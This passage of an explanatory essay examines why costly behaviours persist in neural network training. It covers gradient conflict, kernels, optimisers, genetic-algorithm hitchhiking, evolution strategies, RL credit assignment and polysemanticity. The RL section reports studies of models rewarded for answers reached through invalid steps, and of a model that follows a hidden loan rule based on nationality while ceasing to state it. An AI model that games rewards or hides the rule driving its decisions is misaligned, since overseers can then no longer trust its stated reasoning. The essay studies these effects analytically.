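Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern in real training. When they trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text, stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches) made little or no progress on the rarest words. They also modified a dataset of handwritten digits so that half the examples came from about 10,000 new classes with five examples each. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on that half.

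Rarity alone causes only a delay, but it strengthens the permanent causes. In the one-weight network, multiplying $L_B$ by 0.01 moves the resting point from 0.9 to 0.999, so the few affected examples incur almost the full loss. With a penalty on $v$, rarity can determine whether separation happens at all. If the behaviour's loss is $0.01(w-v)^2$ and the penalty is $v^2$, the best $v$ is only about 1 per cent of $w$, and further training does not change this.

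### How often gradients conflict

Reports seem to disagree on how common gradient conflict is. *PiKE* reports that it is common in vision models trained on several tasks and in small language models but rare in large-scale language model training, where the gradients of different tasks tend to align or be nearly orthogonal (at right angles). Mircea and colleagues found that the gradients of individual tokens oppose each other strongly even at the start of training, and almost completely after the early slowdown.

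The two findings are compatible because they concern different groups of examples. A task's gradient is an average over many tokens, so opposing gradients within the task cancel out before it is compared with another task's gradient. Agreement between broad tasks is therefore weak evidence that there is no conflict over a narrow behaviour such as suppressing the right name.

Summing over weights can also hide conflict between gradients. The gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ have an inner product of 8 and a cosine of 0.8, so they agree by the usual definition, yet they push the second weight in opposite directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in a model trained on different wordings of the same task. The cosines were consistently positive and fairly high, but many individual weights received gradients of opposite sign.

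Sometimes the difference in size between two tasks' gradients matters more than the angle between them. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) examined training on pairs of better and worse answers in the Janus-Pro models, which both interpret and generate images. In the version with a billion weights, the gradients for interpreting and generating conflicted in 79.8 per cent of batches, but only weakly, with an average cosine of $-0.003$. The bigger problem was that interpretation supplied only about 7 per cent of the combined gradient's size. This resembles the case of rare examples, except that the weak gradient belongs to a whole task.

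Conflict does the most damage when group B is missing from the training data, because the term $-(g_B \cdot g_B)$ then disappears and nothing counteracts the side effect. In the one-weight network, training on group A alone takes $w$ to 1 and $L_B$ to 1.00. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of this kind in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Training the model to imitate worked answers to science questions improved its science score but cut its accuracy on logic puzzles from 31 to 10 per cent. Imitation training on four subjects one after another left the model worse at all of them than before, whereas training on a mixture of the four improved its scores on all of them.

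Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers, did much less damage. Science training with this method left the logic score at 31 per cent. Zhu and colleagues point out that the method scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. These relative scores add up to zero, which cancels the part of the gradient that the answers share. The resulting updates for different subjects were almost orthogonal. They were also over a hundred times smaller than the imitation updates, which would have limited the damage whatever their direction.

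Some training methods try to remove conflict between gradients directly. When two gradients conflict, the method proposed by Yu and colleagues subtracts from each the component that opposes the other. They report faster learning and better final performance on several problems, but the method can't remove an unavoidable trade-off. In the one-weight network, the two gradients point in opposite directions whenever the weight is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the opposing components leaves both gradients at zero, so training that begins at $w = 0.5$ stops there, with a loss of 2.5 instead of 0.9. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with bowl-shaped losses, the method ends either at the best joint setting or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, as they are here. They expect random batches to make exact opposition unlikely in practice.

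Later evidence suggests that the amount of conflict between gradients is a poor guide to performance. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that the count did not correlate well with the networks' performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites large studies in which ordinary training matched the specialised methods once researchers had tuned the weight given to each task. The persistence condition helps to explain this, because two non-zero gradients at rest always point in exactly opposite directions, whether the remaining cost is large or tiny.

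### Price's equation and the neural tangent kernel

The condition for $L_B$ is a special case of a rule that applies to any smoothly varying property of a network. Let $x$ be such a property, for example the probability that the network gives a certain answer. If the weights follow the gradient of the loss exactly, $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\nabla x \cdot \nabla L$$

where $\nabla x$ is the list of slopes of $x$ with respect to the weights. Choosing $L_B$ as the property gives the persistence condition.

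This has the same form as Price's equation, a general result in evolutionary theory. In its simplest version, a trait's average changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and fitness. For a network, negative loss replaces fitness and an inner product of gradients replaces covariance. A property that has no effect on the loss can therefore change if it depends on the same weights as something that does affect the loss.

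The inner product of a property's gradient with itself measures how easily training can change that property. Suppose a single weight sets the probability $p$ of a behaviour through a logistic curve, whose slope is $p(1-p)$. The inner product is the square of that slope, which is 0.0625 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$. If each occurrence of the behaviour adds a fixed amount to the loss, training weakens a near-certain behaviour over 600 times more slowly than one that occurs half the time. The near-certain behaviour then persists even without shared weights. The standard language-model loss mostly avoids this slowdown because its slope stays large when a model is confidently wrong.

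When the two properties are outputs of the network, the inner product of their gradients is an entry of the neural tangent kernel, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced. If $z$ is a list of outputs, possibly for different inputs, then

$$K_{ij} = \nabla z_i \cdot \nabla z_j, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = K\beta$$

where $\beta$ lists how steeply the loss falls as each output increases. Lande's equation for several traits, $\Delta\bar{z} = G\beta$, has the same form.

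The match is close enough that a network with two weights and two outputs can reproduce the numbers in the earlier biological example. The outputs have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. Each gradient has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0.8 with the other, so $K$ equals the $G$ of that example. If the loss favours raising the first output, with a slope of 0.5, and lowering the second, with a slope of $-0.1$, the weights move by $0.5(1, 0) - 0.1(0.8, 0.6) = (0.42, -0.06)$ per unit of time. The first output then rises by 0.42 and the second by 0.30, as the two traits did.

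The undated online notes *Fruit of Preterition* explain why the two matrices agree. If $J$ contains the slopes of every trait with respect to every gene and $M$ is the covariance of mutations, then $G = JMJ^\top$. When mutations are independent and equally variable across genes, $M$ drops out, leaving $JJ^\top$, the neural tangent kernel. This is a simplification, because $G$ depends on the genetic variation present in a population, which selection and chance have altered since the mutations arose. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) even calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent", with $G$ adjusting the direction and size of the step.

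The analogy covers pleiotropy but not linkage. Off-diagonal entries in $K$ arise only because the same weights affect both outputs, and a single network has no population in which separate genes could become associated.

The kernel can also be used to test whether a network's weights allow training to separate the capability from the behaviour. In the one-weight network, both depend only on $w$, so their gradients are identical. This corresponds to a genetic correlation of 1, the only case in which selection can't separate two traits. Adding $v$ changes the behaviour's gradient to $(1, -1)$ while the capability's stays at $(1, 0)$. The correlation drops to about 0.71, so separation becomes possible.

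For most networks, this test holds only at the current weights. *Neural Tangent Kernel* shows that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, but it changes in ordinary networks. Suppose the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$, can cancel the behaviour, so that $L_B = (w - uv)^2$. At $u = v = 0$, the gradient of $L_B$ with respect to both is zero, the correlation is exactly 1, and the loss looks permanent. If both start at 0.01 instead, they grow, slowly at first, and bring $L_B$ below 0.005 after a little more than 300 steps.

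### Noise, momentum and adaptive steps

All these equations assume tiny steps along the exact gradient of the full training loss. Theories that use a fixed kernel make further assumptions, including unlimited training time and weights that barely move from their starting values (*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, 2025). The persistence condition doesn't require either of these.

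For language models, the assumption of small steps seems reasonable after the early slowdown. Mircea and colleagues compared the actual change in each token's loss with the change predicted by a straight-line approximation, and the correlation was close to 1. They also found that the loss surface became flatter during the slowdown, which counts against the idea that the loss on tokens rose because training was overshooting.

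The small-step analysis can overstate how long a costly behaviour lasts when training uses larger steps. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) tracked a network learning to sort small photographs into ten classes. Early on, it treated blue sky as a sign of an aeroplane. This lowered the loss on aeroplanes and raised it on other images with sky, and training settled into a narrow valley of the loss where the two gradients balanced. The valley then became steeper, and the weights began to swing across it. Each swing increased the gradient from whichever group was doing worse, and the network slowly came to rely less on sky. When they trained a second network with a very small learning rate, features of this type kept growing.

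Random batches add another effect. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that stochastic gradient descent follows, on average, the slope of a slightly different loss:

$$\tilde{L} = L + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert \nabla L_k \rVert^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of batches in one pass through the data, $L_k$ is the loss on batch $k$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The extra term penalises parameter settings where individual batches have large gradients, even if those gradients cancel out overall, as they do when a capability is balanced against a costly behaviour.

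The penalty doesn't necessarily weaken the behaviour. Suppose each pass through the data in the one-weight example has one batch from group A and one from group B, in random order. With a learning rate of 0.01, the average weight at the end of a pass settles near 0.915 instead of 0.900. The behaviour gets slightly stronger because moving towards $w = 1$ shrinks the steep gradient of the capability by more than it increases the gentler gradient of the behaviour. In the unpenalised two-weight network, every batch has a gradient of zero at $w = v = 1$, so the extra term doesn't shift the solution. Smith and colleagues' result assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches is small, which they acknowledge is an extreme approximation.

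Momentum carries over from earlier steps, so $L_B$ can keep rising for a while after the inequality stops holding. Momentum does not affect where training can settle, because it is zero once the parameters stop changing. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) treats momentum as a bias term added to the gradient's effect and uses a separate factor, the metric, for any rescaling of the steps.

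Adam, a widely used training method, rescales the steps by giving each weight its own step size, based on its recent gradients. If $P$ is the list of step sizes, arranged as a diagonal matrix, the condition for $L_B$ to rise becomes

$$-(g_A \cdot P g_B) > g_B \cdot P g_B$$

The rescaling can make agreeing gradients conflict. The gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ have an inner product of 8, but if the second weight takes steps ten times as large as the first, the rescaled inner product is $9 - 10 = -1$. The resting condition stays the same because all the step sizes are positive, but training may end at a different resting point if there are several. Training may also stall before it reaches one. Yu and colleagues found that Adam got stuck on a two-dimensional test problem, in a steep valley where the gradients conflicted and one was much larger than the other.

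Adaptive step sizes help most when the costly cases are rare. In Kunstner and colleagues' simple model, a method that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient makes equally fast progress on rare and common classes, and Adam behaves similarly. Adam also made progress on the rare words that GPT-2 Small failed to learn with stochastic gradient descent. But this works only if the rare cases have their own weights. A shared weight has a single combined gradient, which common examples dominate, and rescaling that gradient doesn't change its sign.

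Adam also changes how regularisation works. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) analyses AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It proves that, under mild conditions on the settings, if training on the full data set converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the standard conditions for minimising the original loss with no weight larger in magnitude than $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shrinking. The shrinking therefore acts as a limit on the size of each weight rather than a penalty that grows gradually with it.

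With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, AdamW limits weights to a magnitude of 10. The original two-weight network needs only $w = v = 1$, so AdamW would remove the whole cost. But if $v$ has a twentieth of its original influence, it would have to reach 20 to cancel the behaviour. Because $v$ stops at 10, $w$ settles at 0.95 and a cost of about 0.20 remains however long training continues.

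## Hitchhiking in the strict sense: when whole packages are selected

In hitchhiking, unlike in pleiotropy, separable parts spread together because they are copied or rewarded as a unit. The clearest case in computing is the genetic algorithm, and researchers in that field borrowed the word "hitchhiking" from biology.

### The Royal Road

A genetic algorithm searches for a solution by imitating evolution. It keeps a population of candidates, usually strings of 0s and 1s, and scores each one. It copies higher-scoring strings into the next generation more often. Crossover then swaps segments between pairs of strings, and mutation occasionally flips a bit.

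Mitchell, Holland and Forrest (1993), in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, tested the genetic algorithm on a problem they had designed to suit it. Their Royal Road function, R1, takes a string of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all 1s earns 8 points and any other block earns nothing, so the best score is 64. They expected different strings to complete different blocks, which crossover would then combine. They also expected hill climbing, which alters a single string bit by bit, to do badly, because the score doesn't improve until an entire block is right.

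Neither expectation held. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the best string. Random-mutation hill climbing, which flips one random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls, needed 6,179. Two stricter versions, which kept only improvements, never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. Mitchell and Forrest later attribute the difference, in *Fitness Landscapes*, to accepting ties, which lets the search move among the many strings with equal scores.

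Hitchhiking was part of the genetic algorithm's trouble. Suppose one string completes the first block while its next eight bits read 10110100. Its score lets it multiply, and its descendants inherit the four 0s along with the completed block. Strings with 1s in those positions die out, and crossover can bring the 1s back only while some of those strings survive. The closer a 0 is to the block, the less likely crossover is to separate them, as with genes on a chromosome. Of the 63 places where a single cut can fall, only one separates the intact first block from the bit beside it, while 56 separate it from the last bit in the string.

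These 0s don't lower the score at first, since an unfinished block scores zero whatever it contains. They do harm later, when the population no longer has the 1s it needs to finish the next block. The hill climber avoids this because it tests bits one at a time and can flip a useless 0 without disturbing a completed block. Mitchell and colleagues attributed at least part of the slowness to hitchhiking, but did not measure how much.

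They estimated how fast a genetic algorithm could be without hitchhiking by analysing an idealised version that draws a fresh random string each time and saves every new block it finds. Their formula predicts that it would need only about 700 evaluations on R1. No real algorithm can do this, because it requires knowing the blocks in advance, but the analysis suggested some remedies. The population should be large, selection should be slow, mutation should be frequent enough to keep both values in circulation at every position, and crossover should combine blocks quickly. These aims conflict to some extent, since frequent mutation also breaks completed blocks.

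The remedies partly worked. In one variant of the problem, Mitchell and colleagues put 24 irrelevant bits between neighbouring blocks and used a population of 2,000 and much weaker selection. Hitchhiking fell significantly, and every block survived somewhere in the population throughout each run. In another variant, they removed the spacers, doubled the problem to 128 bits and kept the weak selection. The genetic algorithm completed four neighbouring blocks about twice as often as the hill climber, and much faster. Neither method completed eight neighbouring blocks within a million evaluations.

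In *The Cooperative Royal Road*, Ochoa, Lutton and Burke (2007) broke up the package by giving each segment of the string its own population. They scored a segment by joining it to the best current segments from the other populations. A good block in one population could therefore no longer help a 0 in another to spread. On R1, their standard genetic algorithm needed about 22,800 evaluations on average and this method needed about 11,400, which is still nearly twice as many as Mitchell and colleagues' hill climber needed.

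### The objection from separate slopes

Nothing in ordinary gradient descent resembles these strings, because each weight has its own slope. If $w$ affects only the capability and $v$ affects only the behaviour, the loss is $L_A(w) + L_B(v)$, and $v$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{dL_B}{dv}$$

The capability doesn't appear in this equation, so gradient descent changes $v$ to reduce the cost of the behaviour, however much $w$ lowers the loss. A genetic algorithm would instead make more copies of any string in which the benefit of $w$ outweighed the cost of $v$.

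I think the objection succeeds against hitchhiking under exact gradient descent, but it may not apply when the slope is a noisy estimate or when developers select models by other means. Developers often choose between finished networks, keeping or discarding all of a network's weights together. In reinforcement learning, the estimate of each slope usually comes from a reward for a whole sequence of actions.

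### Choosing between whole models

Developers save checkpoints (copies of the weights) as training proceeds, train several variants, and keep whichever scores best. If the selected model has a costly behaviour, they keep that too, even if the behaviour shares no weights with anything useful.

Such a choice acts only weakly on a minor cost. Suppose ten variants differ at random in a capability and in an unrelated costly behaviour. Both effects on the score are normally distributed, and the capability's effect has ten times the standard deviation of the behaviour's. The best-scoring variant will be worse than average on the behaviour about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a variant picked at random. Further gradient descent could still remove the behaviour by adjusting the weights specific to it, but no further training follows a choice made at the end.

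Evolution strategies, a family of training methods that need no gradients, repeat this kind of selection at every step. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used them to train a language model with four billion weights. Each step makes 30 altered copies of the model by adding random noise to every weight, then scores each copy on the task. The weights $\theta$ then change by

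$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $Z_i$ is that copy's standardised score and $\alpha$ is the step size. A single score multiplies the noise in all four billion weights, so changes that did nothing get the same credit as changes that helped.

Averaging over the copies cancels much of the irrelevant noise, but some remains and accumulates. If the score didn't depend on the weights at all, they would follow a random walk, and after $T$ steps the expected squared distance from the start would be $\alpha^2 Td/N$, where $d$ is the number of weights. With Hoy and colleagues' settings, this predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that does use gradients, reached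 similar accuracy on the same tasks but moved the weights by only 1.0 and 1.8. Almost all the weight changes under evolution strategies were therefore passengers.

It is less clear whether these passengers are harmful. After the model was trained on four tasks in turn, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 per cent under GRPO. Its score on an instruction-following test rose 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points under GRPO.

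*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a more consistent decline in a smaller model. The model's score on an arithmetic puzzle levelled off after about 200 steps, but its accuracy on an older test of common sense kept falling, to roughly 10 per cent below its best. Anyone choosing among the later checkpoints by puzzle score alone would have had little reason to avoid the more damaged ones.

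Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that such large movements must cause forgetting. They found that a small subset of larger weight changes produced the gains, most of the other changes contributed little, and other abilities largely survived under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting, which is plausible because both of the other studies trained on only 200 examples per task.

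In all three studies, the passengers were neutral in training, because the tests that revealed the damage did not count towards the training score. If a change lowered the score itself, the average step would work against it, because that step follows the slope of a smoothed version of the reward. The results from evolution strategies therefore show that irrelevant changes can spread in a package, but they are much weaker evidence that changes that lower the score do.

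### Rewarding a whole sequence

Reinforcement learning can bundle separate choices together without copying any weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a standard update, known as REINFORCE, for a language model that writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\big(R - b\big)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the complete answer, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives token $y_t$ after the preceding ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single final reward leaves unclear which tokens were responsible for it. Every token's term is multiplied by the same number, $R - b$. GRPO also gives every token in an answer equal credit.

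The effect is easiest to see with two independent yes-or-no choices, X and Y. Choosing X earns a reward of 1, and choosing Y costs 0.1. Each choice has its own logit, a number that sets its probability through the logistic curve, so the two share no weights. Both probabilities start at 0.5 and there is no baseline. If $q$ is the probability of Y, an episode with reward $R$ changes Y's logit by $R(1-q)$ when Y occurs and by $-Rq$ when it doesn't, multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 1, the four equally likely episodes have these effects:

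| Episode | Reward | Change in Y's logit |
|---|---:|---:|
| X and Y | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| X only | 1.0 | −0.50 |
| Y only | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

An episode containing both choices strongly reinforces Y, even though Y reduced the reward. The average change over the four episodes is only −0.025. This average always has the right sign, because Y occurs without X as often as with it, but individual changes have a standard deviation of about 0.34. While the probabilities stay near 0.5, the accumulated average change takes around 180 episodes to match the typical accumulated noise.

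Chance can therefore establish Y early. Once X is certain, every episode earns either 0.9 or 1, so whichever option for Y occurs becomes more likely next time. If Y still has a probability of 0.5 at that point and the model updates after every episode with a step size of 1, then in roughly a quarter of runs Y's probability reaches 0.99 before it falls to 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, this happens in fewer than one run in 10,000. Averaging each update over many episodes has a similar effect to smaller steps.

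When Y has a probability of 0.99, the average push on it is only about −0.001 per episode. Most episodes contain Y and strengthen it very slightly, and the correction depends on the one episode in a hundred that leaves Y out. Training still removes Y on average, but it may end long before Y is gone.

Subtracting the average reward as a baseline changes this. With X certain and Y at 0.5, the average reward is 0.95. Episodes with Y score 0.05 below the baseline and episodes without it score 0.05 above, so both lower Y's logit by 0.025. But while X is still at 0.5, the average reward is 0.45, and an episode containing both choices raises Y's logit by 0.225. Y therefore has most of its opportunity to hitchhike while X is becoming more common, just as a harmful mutation does while a favourable mutation beside it is spreading.

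GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Once every answer in a group contains X, a reward difference of 0.1 produces as strong an update as a difference of 1. This only works if the group includes answers both with and without Y. If Y has a probability of 0.99, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight answers include one without it, and the other groups produce no update.

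Hitchhiking may also be easier in practice than in this example, because each episode here draws X and Y independently, much as free recombination would reshuffle two genes. In a language model, later tokens depend on earlier ones, so two habits can keep occurring together.

### Rewarded text that contributes nothing

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an example that closely matches the episode containing both X and Y. A database query is correct except for the column it selects, but a training method that combines several rewards credits the whole query, including the wrong column, because the other rewards outweigh the penalty. Many systems don't penalise such a fault at all. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a bad step that doesn't change the answer doesn't lower the reward.

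Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, measured how often this happens in mathematics by counting answers that reached the right result through at least one invalid step, such as a guess. Before reinforcement learning, these flawed answers made up 20 to 40 per cent of correct answers in three language models. When they trained one model with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed at around 30 per cent, so flawed answers became more common overall. If accuracy had risen from 40 to 60 per cent, for example, flawed answers would have risen from 12 to 18 per cent of all attempts.

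Penalising flawed answers as heavily as wrong ones led to significantly better results on a mathematics competition, though the gains came more slowly at first. This suggests the flaws did harm that the original reward didn't measure. But Ding and colleagues found that guesses and shortcuts helped the model reach right answers before it could solve the problems properly, so the reward partly favoured the flaws themselves and they were not purely hitchhiking. The measurements depend on another language model's judgement of which steps were invalid.

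*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that GRPO made solutions more accurate without making the written reasoning more valid. We would expect this if the reward acts on the answer and the reasoning that accompanies it is reinforced too.

A more direct test is to remove the reasoning and see whether the model still gives the same answer. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) reports such a test on a model trained to approve or reject loans according to a hidden rule, such as the applicant's nationality. The model followed the rule in 99.5 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning first, and in 73.6 or 81.3 per cent, depending on the prompt, when forced to answer immediately. The essay concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. The drop could also mean that the reasoning mattered more than the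 essay concludes. If the rule approves half the applicants, guessing would score 50 per cent, so without reasoning the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

The same loan experiments provide better evidence that correlation with reward matters. When mentioning the relevant attribute correlated with correct answers before training, reinforcement learning tended to make the model mention it more. When mentioning it correlated with wrong answers, training tended to suppress it. The model could learn to follow a rule while becoming less likely to state it. In a reply to the essay, a commenter argued that a length penalty would remove most useless reasoning, and its author agreed that this was likely. Useless text would then lower the reward instead of leaving it unchanged, so training would push the model to shorten it.

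Text that looks like a useless hitchhiker can still help the model. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) found that several models mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Removing the illegible text made performance worse, so at least some of it seems to have helped.

Whole answers can also pass from one model to the next, which is more like copying a chromosome. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which grew over several versions of its models, to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. The habit had not shown up as a failed evaluation. The reward scored answers containing these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined. The words then became more common even without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward didn't apply, and many examples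 were found in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

Fine-tuning on a chosen answer trains the new model to imitate every word of it, so at this step the goblins could spread because of whatever else made the answers good. But the reward originally favoured the goblins themselves. They could also have spread to other prompts through shared weights, since the same network writes in both styles. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two routes.

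Some newer methods try to avoid rewarding the whole package together by giving each token its own credit. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* compares the model's predictions with and without the information used to check an answer, and directs each reward mainly to the tokens whose predictions change most. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a model that scores the reasoning process, and estimates how much replacing each token with a blank would change the score. Training with these token rewards took a quarter to a third as many steps to match the best accuracy of training on final answers alone. The method depends on the quality of the scoring model, so a habit that this model wrongly favours would still receive credit.

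## Polysemantic neurons and the price of sharing them

Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, called features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Every weight on such a neuron affects how the network handles all of the neuron's features, so polysemantic neurons are the clearest example of shared weights. In small networks, researchers can measure both the benefit of this sharing and the error it causes.

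Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea that networks share neurons because they have more features to represent than neurons. A layer represents a feature as a direction, a list of numbers that gives the feature's effect on each neuron. Later layers can read the feature back by taking the inner product of its direction with the layer's activity. If two directions are at right angles, their inner product is zero and neither feature disturbs the reading of the other. A layer of 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions that are all at right angles to each other. To represent more features, the layer must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. Features with overlapping directions then cause errors in each other's readings, which are called interference.

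A neuron can be polysemantic without any interference between its features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating the feature directions can produce such a neuron. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents dogs as (0.6, 0.8) and aeroplanes as (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but the inner product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the features don't interfere. Counts of polysemantic neurons can also mislead because of how words work. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes part of the apparent overlap in language models to words with several meanings. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers may just be responding to the word.

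### Two features on one neuron

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass a list of feature values through a narrow layer and reconstruct the list on the other side. Each feature is absent, with a value of 0, on a set share of inputs. Otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1. With $x$ as the list of values, the reconstruction is

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where $W$ holds the feature directions, $b$ is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

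The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one neuron. One option is $W = [1, 0]$, which gives the neuron to the first feature. The best the network can then do for the second is to output its average value every time. The other option is $W = [1, -1]$, which makes the neuron's value $x_1 - x_2$ and the reconstructions

$$x_1' = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_2' = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

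If only the first feature is present, at 0.7, the neuron holds 0.7. The reconstructions are 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0, and both are correct. If both features are present, at 0.7 and 0.4, the neuron holds 0.3 and the reconstructions are 0.3 and 0. Both are too low by 0.4, the smaller feature value.

Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. Ignoring the second feature gives an average loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, while sharing the neuron gives $p^2/3$. For rare features the first expression shrinks in proportion to $p$ and the second in proportion to $p^2$, so sharing becomes a better bargain the rarer the features are:

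| Probability that a feature is present | Loss if one feature is ignored | Loss if both share the neuron |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

With these weights, sharing wins whenever $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

This result depends on the ReLU. Without it, the network would output −0.7 for the second feature whenever the first was 0.7. Elhage and colleagues show that linear networks never benefit from representing more features than they have dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that, for two features on one dimension, even the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

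The error on joint appearances is a costly behaviour in the strict sense. The network underestimates both features whenever they occur together, and those cases can be identified from the input alone. At $p = 0.1$, correcting only those outputs would lower the loss from 0.0033 to 0, whereas switching off the neuron would raise it to 0.067. Further training can't remove the error, because one number can't represent two independent values. Its persistence is therefore the permanent kind, in which no separating weights exist.

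Larger toy models behave similarly, with more elaborate geometry. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features, it represented only the two most important if every feature was always present, but all five if the features were rare, with directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have an inner product of 0.31, so a feature that occurs alone still produces a false reading of almost a third of its value in each neighbour. The trained networks had slightly negative biases, which cut off part of this false reading, and longer directions to compensate.

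As features became rarer or more important, these networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, making it share a dimension with other features, and giving it its own dimension. A small increase in how often a feature appears can therefore cause a sudden rearrangement rather than a gradual reduction in overlap.

### Overlap that nobody needed

Training can also put two features on the same neuron when the network has neurons to spare. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, shows this in a network much like that of Elhage and colleagues. The main addition is a penalty on the total activity of the middle layer.

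The random starting weights give every feature a weak connection to every neuron. Training strengthens each connection in proportion to its current size, because larger connections do more to represent the feature, while the penalty weakens every connection by the same amount. Connections above a certain size therefore grow, and the rest shrink to zero. Each feature tends to end up on the neuron it was most strongly connected to at the start, so two features sometimes end up on the same neuron.

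If the two connections have the same sign, interference pushes both down, and at least one of the features usually loses the neuron. If they have opposite signs, the ReLU hides the overlap, as it does for $W = [1, -1]$, and both features stay. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, a given pair starts on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and about half of these pairs have opposite signs. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore roughly

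$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this predicts two or three shared neurons, even though 900 of the neurons aren't needed. The experiments followed the predicted trend. To make accidental sharing unlikely, the number of neurons has to approach the square of the number of features. Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the neurons can also cause such sharing (*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, 2024).

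This matters for the explanation by shared weights because ablation doesn't distinguish the two origins. Switching off the neuron removes both features whether or not the network needed to share it. In the one-neuron example, the network can represent both features only by sharing the neuron, so it can't have the capability without the interference. In the incidental case, the weights are also shared, but the capability didn't require it, since a network of the same size could have represented both features without overlap.

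A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the training data never contained two features at once, so sharing neurons did no harm and nothing in training pushed against it. The commenter predicted that the shared neurons would largely disappear if features occurred together often enough and training lasted long enough. The reply was that unrelated features seldom occur together in practice, but that someone should indeed test how the frequency of co-occurrence affects the result.

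Timing may also matter. Suppose the features start to occur together only after they have settled on one neuron, and one of them then develops a small connection of size $\epsilon$ to a spare neuron. The activity penalty rises in proportion to $\epsilon$, but the interference falls only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. For a small enough $\epsilon$, the total loss increases, so tiny gradient steps would never begin to separate the features, even if fully separating them would lower the loss. An overlap that was harmless when it formed could therefore persist after it starts to raise the loss.

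The report suggests getting past this barrier by copying the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. If the loss then fell below its earlier level, the network could have avoided the sharing, at least with one more neuron.

### Connections that do only harm

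Overlapping directions also create unwanted connections between features. Multiplying out the weights of the one-neuron network gives

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

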